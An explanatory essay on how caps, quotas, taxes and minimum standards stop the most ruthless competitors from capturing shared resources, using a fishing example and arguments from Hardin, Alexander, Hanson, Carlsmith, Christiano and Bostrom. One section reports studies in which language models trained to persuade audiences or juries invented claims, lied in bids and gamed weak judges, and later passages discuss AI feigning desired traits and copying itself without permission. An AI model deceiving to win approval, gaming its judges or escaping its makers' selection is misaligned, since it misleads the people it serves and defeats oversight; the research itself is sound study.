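# How caps, quotas and commons rules keep shared resources from the most ruthless competitors

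## What does it mean for the most ruthless competitor to capture a shared resource?

Fishing grounds, pastures, groundwater and the atmosphere are shared resources, which economists also call common-pool resources. Many parties can draw on them, keeping people out is hard, and whatever one party takes is unavailable to the others. Each party's share depends partly on skill, luck and equipment. It can also depend on how much else a party will give up to get more, such as sleep, safety, honesty or care for other people. Societies have tried various rules to stop the resource from going to whoever gives up the most, and a small invented case shows what each rule does.

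Suppose four boats share a fishing ground that yields 400 tonnes of fish in a season, divided in proportion to the hours each boat fishes. Each crew fishes ten hours a day, sleeps ashore and services its safety gear, and each lands 100 tonnes. Nobody owns the ground and nobody can turn a boat away, which economists call open access. Then one crew stops sleeping ashore and servicing its life raft and alarms, which frees another ten hours a day for fishing. The boats now fish a total of 50 hours a day, and that crew fishes 20 of them. It lands 160 tonnes, while the other three land 80 each.

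A ruthless agent is a person, firm, state or machine that gives up more of its other values than its rivals do in order to gain resources. The sleepless crew fits this definition even if its members are kind to everyone. An agent captures a shared resource when its share grows because of what it gave up, even if it doesn't take the whole resource. The crew's share of the ground grew this way from 25 to 40 per cent.

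A harbour authority could set a total cap, a limit on what all the boats together may take. If it closes the ground after 300 tonnes, more fish survive to breed, but the sleepless crew still gets two-fifths of the catch, 120 tonnes. The authority could also divide the cap into quotas, giving each boat 75 tonnes. Fisheries regulators call such a quota a catch share when they set it as a percentage of the yearly limit. According to *Catch Shares*, a guide from NOAA Fisheries, the US agency for ocean fishing, holders must stop fishing when they reach their limit, and in most cases they can sell or lease their shares.

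Once quotas can be sold, one owner can buy up the rest. A share cap limits how much any one party may hold or use. With a cap of 30 per cent, no owner could collect more than 90 of the 300 tonnes. *Fair Shares* (2026), the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' analysis of the American programmes, lists this rule in its glossary as an "excessive share cap".

The authority could also set a minimum standard, which forbids everyone from making a particular sacrifice, instead of limiting the catch. A rule that all crews must sleep ashore and service their gear would return the four boats to ten hours. A real standard of this type is the International Labour Organization's treaty on fishing, the *Convention (No.188) concerning Work in the Fishing Sector* (2007). The ITF, a federation of transport workers' unions, says the treaty entered into force in November 2017, after ten states had ratified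 it, and lists safety on board and sufficient rest among its aims.

### Ruin under open access

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of what happens without such rules. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked what a herdsman gains by adding one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing falls on every herdsman, so his own part of the loss is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and then another, and so does everyone else until the pasture fails. (The arithmetic needs a condition that Hardin left unstated. If each extra animal did exactly 1 unit of damage, four herdsmen who each added one would break even. If it does 2, a herdsman who acts alone gains 1 and loses a half, but when all four act, each gains 1 and loses 2.)

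Hardin's main subject was population, and he wanted limits on the freedom to have children. Most economists who later borrowed his phrase ignored that part of his argument, though it comes closest to the problem of the ruthless agent. He argued that appeals to conscience work only on people who have one. Those people have fewer children, so the rest make up a larger part of the next generation, whether the attitude passes through genes or upbringing. This is selection, in which types that gain resources faster come to hold a growing share, whether or not anyone intends it. Hardin wrote that voluntary taxes "would favor the conscienceless", and proposed instead "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

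Garrett Hardin, in his entry for the economics encyclopedia at Econlib, described the spoiling of a commons in two stages. First, a single "nonangel" gains an advantage over neighbours who restrain themselves. Then some of those neighbours see that they are losing and stop restraining themselves too. On a fishing ground, the first stage might be one crew staying out all night, and the second begins when another crew decides to do the same.

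Hardin (1998) wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that the most serious mistake in his 1968 paper was leaving out the word "unmanaged". Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) objected more sharply in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* that he had described open access and called it a commons. In a true commons, a community owns the resource, sets the terms of use and can exclude outsiders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career documenting communities that did this successfully. Some old English pastures survived under a custom called stinting, a quota that allowed each herdsman a fixed number of animals. The absence of rules, rather than sharing alone, therefore leads to ruin.

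### From fish to everything else

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the writer Scott Alexander extended this logic well beyond pastures, naming the competitive process after an ancient god. The blogger Zvi summarises the essay's fourteen cases in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. They include fishermen who will not pay for filters that would benefit the whole group, firms in cutthroat markets that cannot pay a living wage, and countries that arm because other countries do.

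In Alexander's general pattern, parties compete for one thing, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else. Those who make the trade prosper, and their rivals copy them or drop out. The remaining competitors end up about where they were relative to each other, but all of them have lost what they gave up. Then somebody finds the next trade. If the competition is intense enough and lasts long enough, the competitors eventually trade away every value they can exchange for an advantage. When all four boats fish 20 hours a day, each is back at 100 tonnes, with little sleep and no working life raft, and the next gain may go to the crew that falsifies its logbook.

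Alexander named four things that hold the process back. Resources may be so plentiful that nobody has to compete hard. Physical limits may make the cruel option inefficient. The competition may reward something people want, as when firms have to please customers. And the parties may coordinate. He expected only coordination to last as technology improves.

In the short run, physical limits matter more than that, because tired people work badly. If a sleepless crew catches only as much in 20 hours as a rested crew does in 12, the boat that gives up sleep lands 114 tonnes instead of 160. A crew that values its rest and safety at 30 tonnes of fish would not give up sleep for an extra 14.

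Zvi generalises this objection. He says that people do not keep finding poison in their coffee, that most military budgets stay at a reasonable fraction of the economy, and that giving up everything of value "almost always isn't" the more efficient course. He acknowledges that he has not yet justified the last claim, and he exempts very powerful optimisers such as an advanced AI. His examples are evidence against the view that ordinary competition will soon destroy all value. But they do not refute Alexander's conditional claim about what happens when a sacrifice does give competitors an advantage and nothing stops them from making it.

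### Races, and competition that one party wants

Alexander's pattern includes trades that every competitor regrets and trades that suit one competitor very well. These situations call for different remedies, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate them.

To start with the regretted kind, suppose each of the four crews values its nights ashore and its working gear at 30 tonnes of fish. While all four rest, each gets 100 tonnes of fish plus that 30, or 130 in total. The first crew to stop resting gets 160. The second crew then does better to copy it (133 if it copies, 110 if it rests), and so does the third (114 against 97) and then the fourth (100 against 87). All four end up with 100 instead of 130.

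This is a race, meaning competition that leaves every party worse off than an available agreement would. The crew that started the race would have refused a pact while it was alone at 160. With everyone at 100, it wants one as much as the others do, provided they keep to it. Carlsmith's examples are arms build-ups and a rush to colonise space in which each side burns resources to move faster. Getting everyone to keep an agreement may be very difficult, but every party in a race wants it to succeed.

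In another case, the fishing ground is the same but what the crews care about has changed. Three crews value their rest and safety at 70 tonnes of fish, which is more than they would gain by copying the fourth crew's hours. The fourth places no value on rest or safety, so it fishes 20 hours a day and lands 160 tonnes. A pact would cut its catch by 60 tonnes and give it nothing it wants, so it declines.

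| What each outcome is worth to a crew, in tonnes of fish | All four rest | One crew fishes long hours | All four fish long hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: every crew values rest and safety at 30 | 130 each | 160 for that crew, 110 for each of the others | 100 each |
| Harder case: one crew values them at 0, the others at 70 | 100 for that crew, 170 for each of the others | 160 for that crew, 150 for each of the others | 100 each |

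The three crews also cannot profit by buying off the fourth. The pact is worth 20 tonnes to each of them, or 60 in all, and the fourth crew would want exactly 60 in compensation. Parties who end a race can share what they would have wasted on it, but here, by the crews' own valuations, there is no waste to save.

Carlsmith takes this to an extreme with agents he calls locusts, which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them. A crew of locusts would enjoy the all-night fishing itself, so it would turn down the pact even with all four boats at 20 hours and no extra catch to gain. Holding back as an example to others makes sense in a race, because they may do the same, but locusts will take the fish. The possibility matters only if the "strategy-stealing assumption" is false. Under that assumption, agents with better values can match their rivals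 by copying their methods.

If an offer to coordinate fails, the only remaining option is to prevent such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such prevention. He also calls it scary, because the powers needed could produce tyranny or stagnation.

He admits that the locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he made them want what an agreement would forbid. One of his listeners objected that real cases will be "half-locusts", and he replied that the same points would apply by degrees. In the boat example, if the fourth crew valued its rest and safety at 10 tonnes, it would accept the pact in return for 50 tonnes, and the others could give up to 60. The night fishing would stop, but the fourth crew would still end the season with at least 150 tonnes, its own 100 plus what the others gave it.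 So an agreement among partly ruthless parties can end the waste while barely reducing what the most ruthless one captures.

Hardin uses his favourite illustration, bank robbery, for both situations. In the 1998 essay, he might like to rob banks himself but is unwilling to let other people do it, so he supports a law against it. A party to a race reasons the same way. In 1968 the law also binds "would-be robbers", who never agreed to it and whose lost freedom "we neither deny nor regret". Majority coercion can cover both kinds of people, but the reluctant citizen mainly needs assurance that others will obey, whereas the committed robber has to be stopped.

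It is hard to tell from the quayside whether a crew stays out because it fears falling behind or because it prefers to, since the hours are the same. Offering an enforceable pact is a useful but rough test, because a crew that fears falling behind may still refuse if it distrusts the enforcement or is holding out for a larger quota.

### What "ruthless" does not mean

If the first boat had landed its 160 tonnes because its skipper read the tides better, while its crew slept ashore every night, the other crews would have lost just as much fish. But nobody would have given up anything of value, and if the others learned to read the tides as well, nobody would be worse off than at the start. People usually hope competition will produce this kind of efficiency. Equipment is less clear-cut. A net that saves fuel is a plain gain, but a bigger engine bought only to reach the same fish first is a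 cost that rivals then have to match, and that race can ruin all four crews even if they are decent people. At Econlib, Hardin blames this kind of spending for vast overinvestment in boats where governments limit only the total catch or the number of fishing days.

A large share does not prove ruthlessness either. NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions* mentions that some holders of catch shares choose to sell, which leaves the fishery in fewer hands, and that regional councils can impose limits. The buyer may run unsafe boats, have lower costs, or have started with more money. A share cap treats all these buyers alike because it limits how much they hold, regardless of how they acquired it.

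Ruthless conduct can also take over a resource while every competitor's share stays small. In 1960, eight years before "The Tragedy of the Commons", Hardin argued that unrestrained competition leaves a single victor. The economist Gordon Tullock answered, as Frischmann and colleagues recount, that one type of enterprise might replace another by multiplying, without any firm becoming a monopoly. If a hundred boats each took 1 per cent of the catch and none carried a working life raft, they would still comply with any cap that allowed each boat 1 per cent or more.

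## Does the resource really go to whoever gives up the most?

Tullock's answer to Hardin was that a type of enterprise can take over a trade without any one firm growing large. How long that takes depends on how much faster the type grows. Suppose a coast has two types of fishing firm that both put their profits into more boats. Careful firms grow at a rate of g a year. Ruthless firms skip maintenance and grow at g + s, where s is their advantage. After t years the careful fleet has multiplied by e^(gt) and the ruthless fleet by e^((g+s)t), where e is about 2.718, so the ratio of ruthless to careful boats has multiplied by e^(st). Because g cancels out, the ratio shifts at the same pace in good decades and bad ones, and a total cap that shrinks both fleets in proportion does not slow it.

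A type that starts with 1 per cent of the boats has odds of 1 to 99. It reaches half the boats when e^(st) equals 99, so st is about 4.6. This takes about 230 years with an advantage of 2 per cent a year, and about 23 years with an advantage of 20 per cent.

| Years at an advantage of 2% a year | Years at an advantage of 20% a year | Ruthless share of the boats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 5 | 3% |
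| 100 | 10 | 7% |
| 230 | 23 | 50% |
| 460 | 46 | 99% |

The early part of this curve makes the ruthless firms' progress easy to underestimate. After a century at 2 per cent, they still make up a small share of the fleet, but more than two-fifths of the time they need to reach half of it has passed.

The arithmetic also assumes that ruthless firms turn extra fish into extra boats, run the new boats the same way, and keep their advantage throughout. If careful firms find a harmless way to match them after ten years, an advantage of 20 per cent will have raised the ruthless share to 7 per cent, where it stays. Ruthlessness can also cause losses that outweigh its gains. If skipping maintenance adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth but sinks 6 per cent of the boats each year, s is about minus 1 per cent and the ruthless share shrinks. A firm that makes a sacrifice wins the resource only if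 the sacrifice produces growth that rivals can't get by giving up less, and only if the competition lasts long enough.

### A frontier without owners

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a case where all of this holds. He wanted to know why nobody from another star has visited Earth. In his model, colonists travel between "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships, called seeds, towards oases farther out. The first seed to land on an unclaimed oasis keeps it, because ownership is hard to enforce when ships travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson also assumes that colonists want different things, that colonies decide for themselves, and that the process runs long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

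Suppose each colony at the front produces two successful daughter colonies on average. A colony could get ahead of its neighbours by launching its seeds earlier or sending them farther and accepting fewer survivors. Its descendants would then form the new front. Colonies can keep making this trade until each produces exactly one successful daughter on average, when the front is moving at the highest speed anyone can sustain. At that point, if an oasis can supply a million seeds, an average of 999,999 fail along the way.

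A colony at this front that keeps half its resources for its own enjoyment launches half as many seeds. At the same speed, it can expect half a daughter colony, and after ten generations its expected number of descendants at the front is less than a thousandth. It could survive by travelling more slowly, but then it would find the best oases taken. However, Hanson predicts that the colonists at the front would pass over many oases, and that the few stragglers would hurry after them instead of starting slow projects, leaving large regions with unused resources.

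He quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who in 1983 expected selection to work the other way. They thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle the galaxy. This would require nearly every aggressive civilisation to destroy itself, because a single survivor could spread faster than all the peaceful ones.

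The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that good values need hardly slow space colonists down. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts care only about spreading. The Eudaimonians can travel at nearly full speed if they put off their goal until they have reached the farthest galaxies. The only extra cargo they need is the instruction to create happy people later. A probe already has to carry an enormous store of data to navigate and build more probes, and Shulman supposed that the instruction might add a billionth to it. Since data storage may be a small part of the probe's mass, the extra load might slow travel by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts covered 10 billion light years, which is far less than the chance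 differences between journeys.

These fractions are guesses, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact size. In the growth formula, Shulman makes s tiny and also limits t. In an endless universe, even a trillionth would eventually give the Locusts nearly everything. In the actual universe, expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the contest ends after billions of light years. If the two sides end with equal shares and waste little, the Eudaimonians get about half of what they would have had alone.

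The probes must also copy their instructions faithfully for all that time, which Shulman thinks error-correcting codes make feasible. The Eudaimonians must be patient enough to compete first and enjoy what they win later. As long as burning a star system helps them claim more territory, they have to burn some too, though they would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out. Settled systems must also take few resources to defend. Otherwise, the Eudaimonians must keep putting resources into weapons after they stop expanding, and the competition continues indefinitely.

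### Copying the ruthless

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up by doing what the Locusts do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could use any such strategy first. Christiano's version concerns AI systems with aims that people don't share. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy and can decide later what to do with the influence.

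Suppose AI systems hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99. People could form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have, and each group could copy what the AI systems do. By symmetry, all hundred parties should do equally well, so people should keep 99 per cent in the long run.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to reason with, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning to make it do what they want. A more ordinary one is that people spend money on things other than gaining influence. If AI systems devote everything to gaining influence and people devote a tenth of what they have, he would not be surprised if the systems' share rose from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

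Carlsmith is more worried about the disadvantages decent agents may face. They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and the most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny they could not accept. They may stop to reflect while others act. They may have frail human bodies to protect, which enemies can threaten. Their rivals may not care what their own successors value, and so can skip the work of making sure those successors share their values. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt.

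Whether these handicaps are ruinous depends on whether they set an agent back once or every year. Suppose two equal parties can both grow at 5 per cent a year, but one spends ten years deciding what it values before it starts. The other gets ahead by a factor of 1.65 and holds 62 per cent of the total from then on. The loss is large but does not grow. Protecting a fixed number of people takes a shrinking share of a growing economy. A refusal to lie is more serious if lying brings an advantage every year, because s then stays above zero for as long as the refusal lasts. Where the first to arrive keeps the resource, as in Hanson's model, even one delay can cause a permanent loss.

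A rival that values growth for its own sake is even harder to copy, because anyone who wants resources for some other purpose would defeat that purpose by copying it. Carlsmith imagines his locusts burning a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Even a machine that wants only to make paper clips, the usual villain in these discussions, would refuse that trade because it needs the galaxy to make them.

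Burning a galaxy may not add any speed. That depends on physics in which Carlsmith says he is no expert. Locusts may also never arise. Only some of the possible rivals to good values will ever exist, though it would be astonishing if good values were a match for all of them. An asymmetry can also favour the better side. Christiano notes that a hostile AI could threaten people with an engineered plague, but would itself rely on complex infrastructure, which might be more fragile than the people.

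### Training for an audience's approval

Experiments with language models test a smaller version of the claim. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different biographies and chose between the messages as each of them.

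The simplest form of training taught the model to write more like the message most of the audience preferred. A second form, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what audience members thought of both messages. El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models write about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had another model, GPT-4o, check the results for false or harmful content. Throughout, the models had instructions to stay truthful.

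The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests against the untrained one. The deception columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or as disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won, in points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
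| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth. Populist language, which El and Zou also count as a harm, rose in the campaign statements from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts also rose, but stayed below 2 per cent.

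The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look worse by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The gain comes from the simpler training method, but the rise comes from training with text feedback. That rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained Llama had exactly the same rate of deceptive pitches.

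False claims also can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. The trained model won about 6 more contests in every hundred, while the number of misleading pitches per hundred rose by about 0.3. Unless GPT-4o missed nearly all the deception, the model mostly learned other ways to sell. Real people also preferred the trained model's description, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism again rose. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

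A later experiment on a different task produced a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model acted as the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to spot. Another acted as a juror who initially put the probability of conviction at 10 per cent. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that figure. The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised it to 59 per cent on average before training and to 96 per cent after 100 training steps. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

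Wei and colleagues then compared 8,800 of these games and found that invention and misrepresentation were associated with success, but so were honest methods such as logical argument. A reward for persuasion alone does not distinguish between the honest and dishonest methods. The researchers got a better balance of persuasion and honesty when they told the models which methods were acceptable, showed them some honest examples and penalised the dishonest methods than when they used any one of these measures alone.

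Models can also drift this way without retraining. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models bid for contracts from a client who could not check their claims. Each model then rewrote its own instructions after seeing how the bidding went. When permitted to deceive, Qwen went from winning 12 per cent of its bids to 56 per cent after this rewriting, and it made false claims more often. Before the rewriting, though, restrained bidders did better than those that lied constantly. In one pairing, permission to deceive lowered the win rate from 80 to 66 per cent. The restrained bidders still made at least one false claim in 92 per cent of sessions, but they made fewer overall. The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable in this setting, but a single revision is not enough to establish that.

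Such training does not always visibly change behaviour. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change after 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Why the ruthless often lose

El and Zou's simulated customers judged every contest afresh, so they could not refuse to deal with a seller who had lied before. Real people remember past conduct. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, give the example of the airline Pan Am. The 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In the growth formula, a bad reputation lowers s. If cutting corners adds 5 percentage points to a firm's yearly growth, but wary customers and lenders reduce it by 7, s is minus 2 per cent. A type of firm that starts with half the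 market would then have 1 per cent after 230 years.

Alliances work against the ruthless too, if the decent outnumber them. Christiano points out that a large majority need not copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop that minority. People who prefer to work with those who share their values also gain more from doing so when there are more of them. But a small group whose members share one simple, explicit goal may find it easier to act together than a large coalition that has to agree on how to govern itself. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might also threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority has no matching threat to make.

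If defence is easier than attack, a ruthless neighbour can outgrow the others and still be unable to take what they hold. Nobody knows whether defence is easier in space, where the question matters a great deal. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident other people are on this point.

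Zvi thinks the pessimists are assuming perfect competition without noticing it. In that case many sellers offer identical goods, buyers know everything, and new firms enter freely, so the price falls to the cost of production and no seller can afford to hold anything back. Competition is usually less intense than this. Kingdoms do not reliably expand to their breaking points, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Such cases suggest that s in the growth formula is usually small or negative, or that it seldom lasts, though a type with a steady advantage of 2 per cent would also look unimportant after a hundred years. Carlsmith similarly points out that a century of success for liberal institutions is a small sample of the political arrangements that people or machines might try.

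### When somebody does the choosing

Selection also has a different result when somebody controls who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich made this point in reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems in a competitive market may well meet all three conditions. Dogs meet them too, yet people have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient. Breeders often killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating, so in those breeds aggressive dogs left fewer offspring.

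On this view, AI systems are domesticated for now, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. But domestication does not make them safe, since breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army that wanted lethal machines could select for them in the same way. In a market, customers choose, and Carlsmith adds that their preferences count only in proportion to their money.

Choosers can also select only for what they can detect. Boudry and Friederich observe that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and investigators looked into every accident. A buyer reading one of El and Zou's sales pitches has less to go on. After text feedback, one model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, and a buyer who saw only the pitch could not have known that the original listing did not mention silicone. *Debate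 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the same dependence on the chooser. Models instructed to mislead still learned to solve problems correctly, but with a weak judge one debater went on bluffing and inventing errors.

An AI system that understood which traits its makers were selecting for might pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. The Old Bailey experiment weakens this reassurance, though it concerns dishonesty rather than selfishness. The prosecutor model became more dishonest without any hidden aim, because it was rewarded as the juror's belief grew. Wei and colleagues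 also found that the models became worse during training at recognising invented claims as false.

The argument from domestication stops applying once AI systems can copy themselves without anyone's permission. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare this to animals going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that if such systems varied and competed for computing time and money, selection could favour the selfish ones and the danger to people would be grave.

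## How do caps, taxes and minimum standards change who wins?

Governments can seldom choose the winners of a competition directly, but they can change how much competitors earn from each kind of conduct. Economists work out the effects with models called contests, in which each party spends something it can't get back to try to win a prize.

Suppose two boat owners compete for a catch worth 90 and split it in proportion to their effort, so an owner who puts in 20 of the 30 units of effort gets 60. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2022), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, use this formula for a party's chance of winning a whole prize, and note that it can also describe how parties share one. Each unit of effort costs the ruthless owner 1, for fuel, and the careful owner 2, because he also pays for his crew's rest and safety gear.

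Each owner adds effort until another unit would cost more than it brings in. They reach that point when the ruthless owner puts in 20 units of effort and the careful owner puts in 10. One more unit would bring the ruthless owner slightly less than the 1 it costs him, and the careful owner slightly less than the 2 it costs him. The ruthless owner gets two-thirds of the catch, worth 60, and spends 20, for a net gain of 40. The careful owner gets the remaining third, worth 30, and also spends 20, for a net gain of 10.

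Now the harbour authority caps effort at 10 units per owner, much as it might limit each boat's hours at sea. Both owners use all 10 units and get 45 each. The ruthless owner's net gain falls from 40 to 35, while the careful owner's rises from 10 to 25. Their combined gain rises from 50 to 60. The ruthless owner has a reason to oppose the cap, but the careful owner gains enough to pay him to accept it.

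A stricter cap would need no payment. With a limit of 4 units each, the ruthless owner nets 41 and the careful owner 37, both more than they made without a rule. The ruthless owner still gives up 15 of the catch, but he saves 16 in fuel. Both owners gain under any limit below 5 units, so the contest is a race, even though the ruthless owner would reject the 10-unit cap. When a ruthless party rejects a moderate limit, a negotiator may do better to propose a tighter one.

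### Four tools compared

The same calculation works for other rules. The table leaves out what rest and safety gear are worth to the crews.

| Rule | Effort of the ruthless and careful owners | Ruthless owner's share | Net gains of the ruthless and careful owners | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 and 10 | 67% | 40 and 10 | 0 |
| Total cap that cuts the catch to 60 | 13.3 and 6.7 | 67% | 26.7 and 6.7 | 0 |
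| Effort cap of 10 each | 10 and 10 | 50% | 35 and 25 | 0 |
| Effort cap of 4 each | 4 and 4 | 50% | 41 and 37 | 0 |
| Tax of 1 on every unit of effort | 10.8 and 7.2 | 60% | 32.4 and 14.4 | 18 |
| Tax of 1 on effort without rest and safety gear | 11.25 each | 50% | 22.5 each | 11.25 |
| Minimum standard for rest and safety gear | 11.25 each | 50% | 22.5 each | 0 |

As with the four boats, a total cap leaves the shares unchanged. Here both owners cut their effort by a third. A tax of one-third on everyone's catch would lead to the same effort and the same shares, but the authority would collect the 30 that the total cap leaves in the sea.

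A share cap of 50 per cent would hold the ruthless owner to 45. But suppose a second ruthless owner arrives. The two ruthless owners then make 22.5 units of effort each and take 45 each. The careful owner stays in port, because his first unit of effort would cost 2 and bring in slightly less than 2. Nobody holds more than half the catch, and ruthless owners hold all of it. This is the takeover by type that Tullock described. (One owner may also get round a share cap by posing as several.)

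The effect of a tax depends on what the authority taxes. A charge of 1 on every unit of effort raises the ruthless owner's unit cost from 1 to 2 and the careful owner's from 2 to 3. The careful owner's cost falls from double his rival's to one and a half times, and the ruthless owner's share falls to 60 per cent. If the authority taxes only effort made without rest and safety gear, the two owners' costs become equal, and so do their shares.

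A tax on the trait can also stop selection. Suppose ruthless firms grow at 5 per cent a year and careful firms at 4. Starting from 1 per cent of the boats, the ruthless firms would hold half after about 460 years. A 20 per cent tax on their growth cuts it to 4 per cent, which keeps their share where it was when the tax began. A 25 per cent tax would shrink their share. But the authority has to keep measuring the advantage, because if the ruthless firms find a way to grow at 6 per cent, the tax has to rise to 33 per cent.

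Under a minimum standard, all owners must provide rest and safety gear, so the ruthless owner's costs rise to 2 and each owner gets an equal share of the catch. Effort and net gains are the same as under the targeted tax, but the 11.25 that the authority would have collected instead pays for rest and working life rafts for the ruthless owner's crew. The authority also only has to check that the gear is on board and the crew has slept, rather than work out how large the ruthless owner's advantage is.

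The standard reduces the owners' effort from 30 units to 22.5 but raises their spending on it from 40 to 45, because evenly matched rivals have more reason to compete hard. Sports organisers rely on this effect. Chowdhury and colleagues describe how racing officials make the favourite horses carry extra weight, and how amateur golfers perform better when a handicap evens up the tournament. Most of the research they survey assumes that the organiser wants as much effort as possible. But where effort burns fuel or depletes fish stocks, an authority that evens up the contest may increase what it was trying to reduce.

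### Changing which traits win

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares bans, taxes and subsidies as remedies for selection over a very long period. In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and then hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, choose their words and eventually make their decisions. Those who delegate the most are more efficient and multiply faster, and the winning systems might be extremely capable but not conscious. In another scenario, the winners are conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom asks what could be done if competition led to such outcomes by default, without claiming that it will. He calls agents who keep their consciousness and their enjoyment of life "eudaemonic".

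He sees only two remedies. People could prevent the other agents from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents do best in at least part of the economy. He calls the second modifying the fitness function, meaning the relation between an agent's traits and how fast it multiplies.

Bostrom thinks prevention alone can't work, for two reasons. First, error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but new characters can also emerge when minds learn, acquire new abilities or combine parts in new ways. Blocking all of that might require a society that permits no experiments and never changes. Second, some people alive today would give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves. If even a few of them were present at the start, their copies would spread, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter"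 as the main remedy, though he would accept it in particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems hostile to human values.

The prevention Carlsmith argues for includes keeping dangerous agents weak, and a tax that slows their growth would do that. His case differs from this one mostly on whether a society could stop such agents from existing at all.

A government could change which traits win by banning the outsourcing of mental work. Bostrom considers this crude, because much of that outsourcing would be useful. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people still outsource the tasks where it brings the largest returns. He also doesn't want to drive out every other kind of agent, because unfeeling robots that own property might increase the resources eudaemonic agents have, even while reducing their share of the world's total.

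The tax can be lower if the revenue goes to the careful firms. In the example where ruthless firms grow at 5 per cent and careful firms at 4, a tax without the subsidy had to take 20 per cent of ruthless growth, which held both types to 4 per cent. If each type owns half the boats and the careful firms receive the revenue, a 10 per cent tax brings both to 4.5 per cent. If the ruthless firms already own nine-tenths of the boats, a 2 per cent tax is enough because the revenue comes from nine times as many boats as it supports, but by then the ruthless firms may be able to block the tax.

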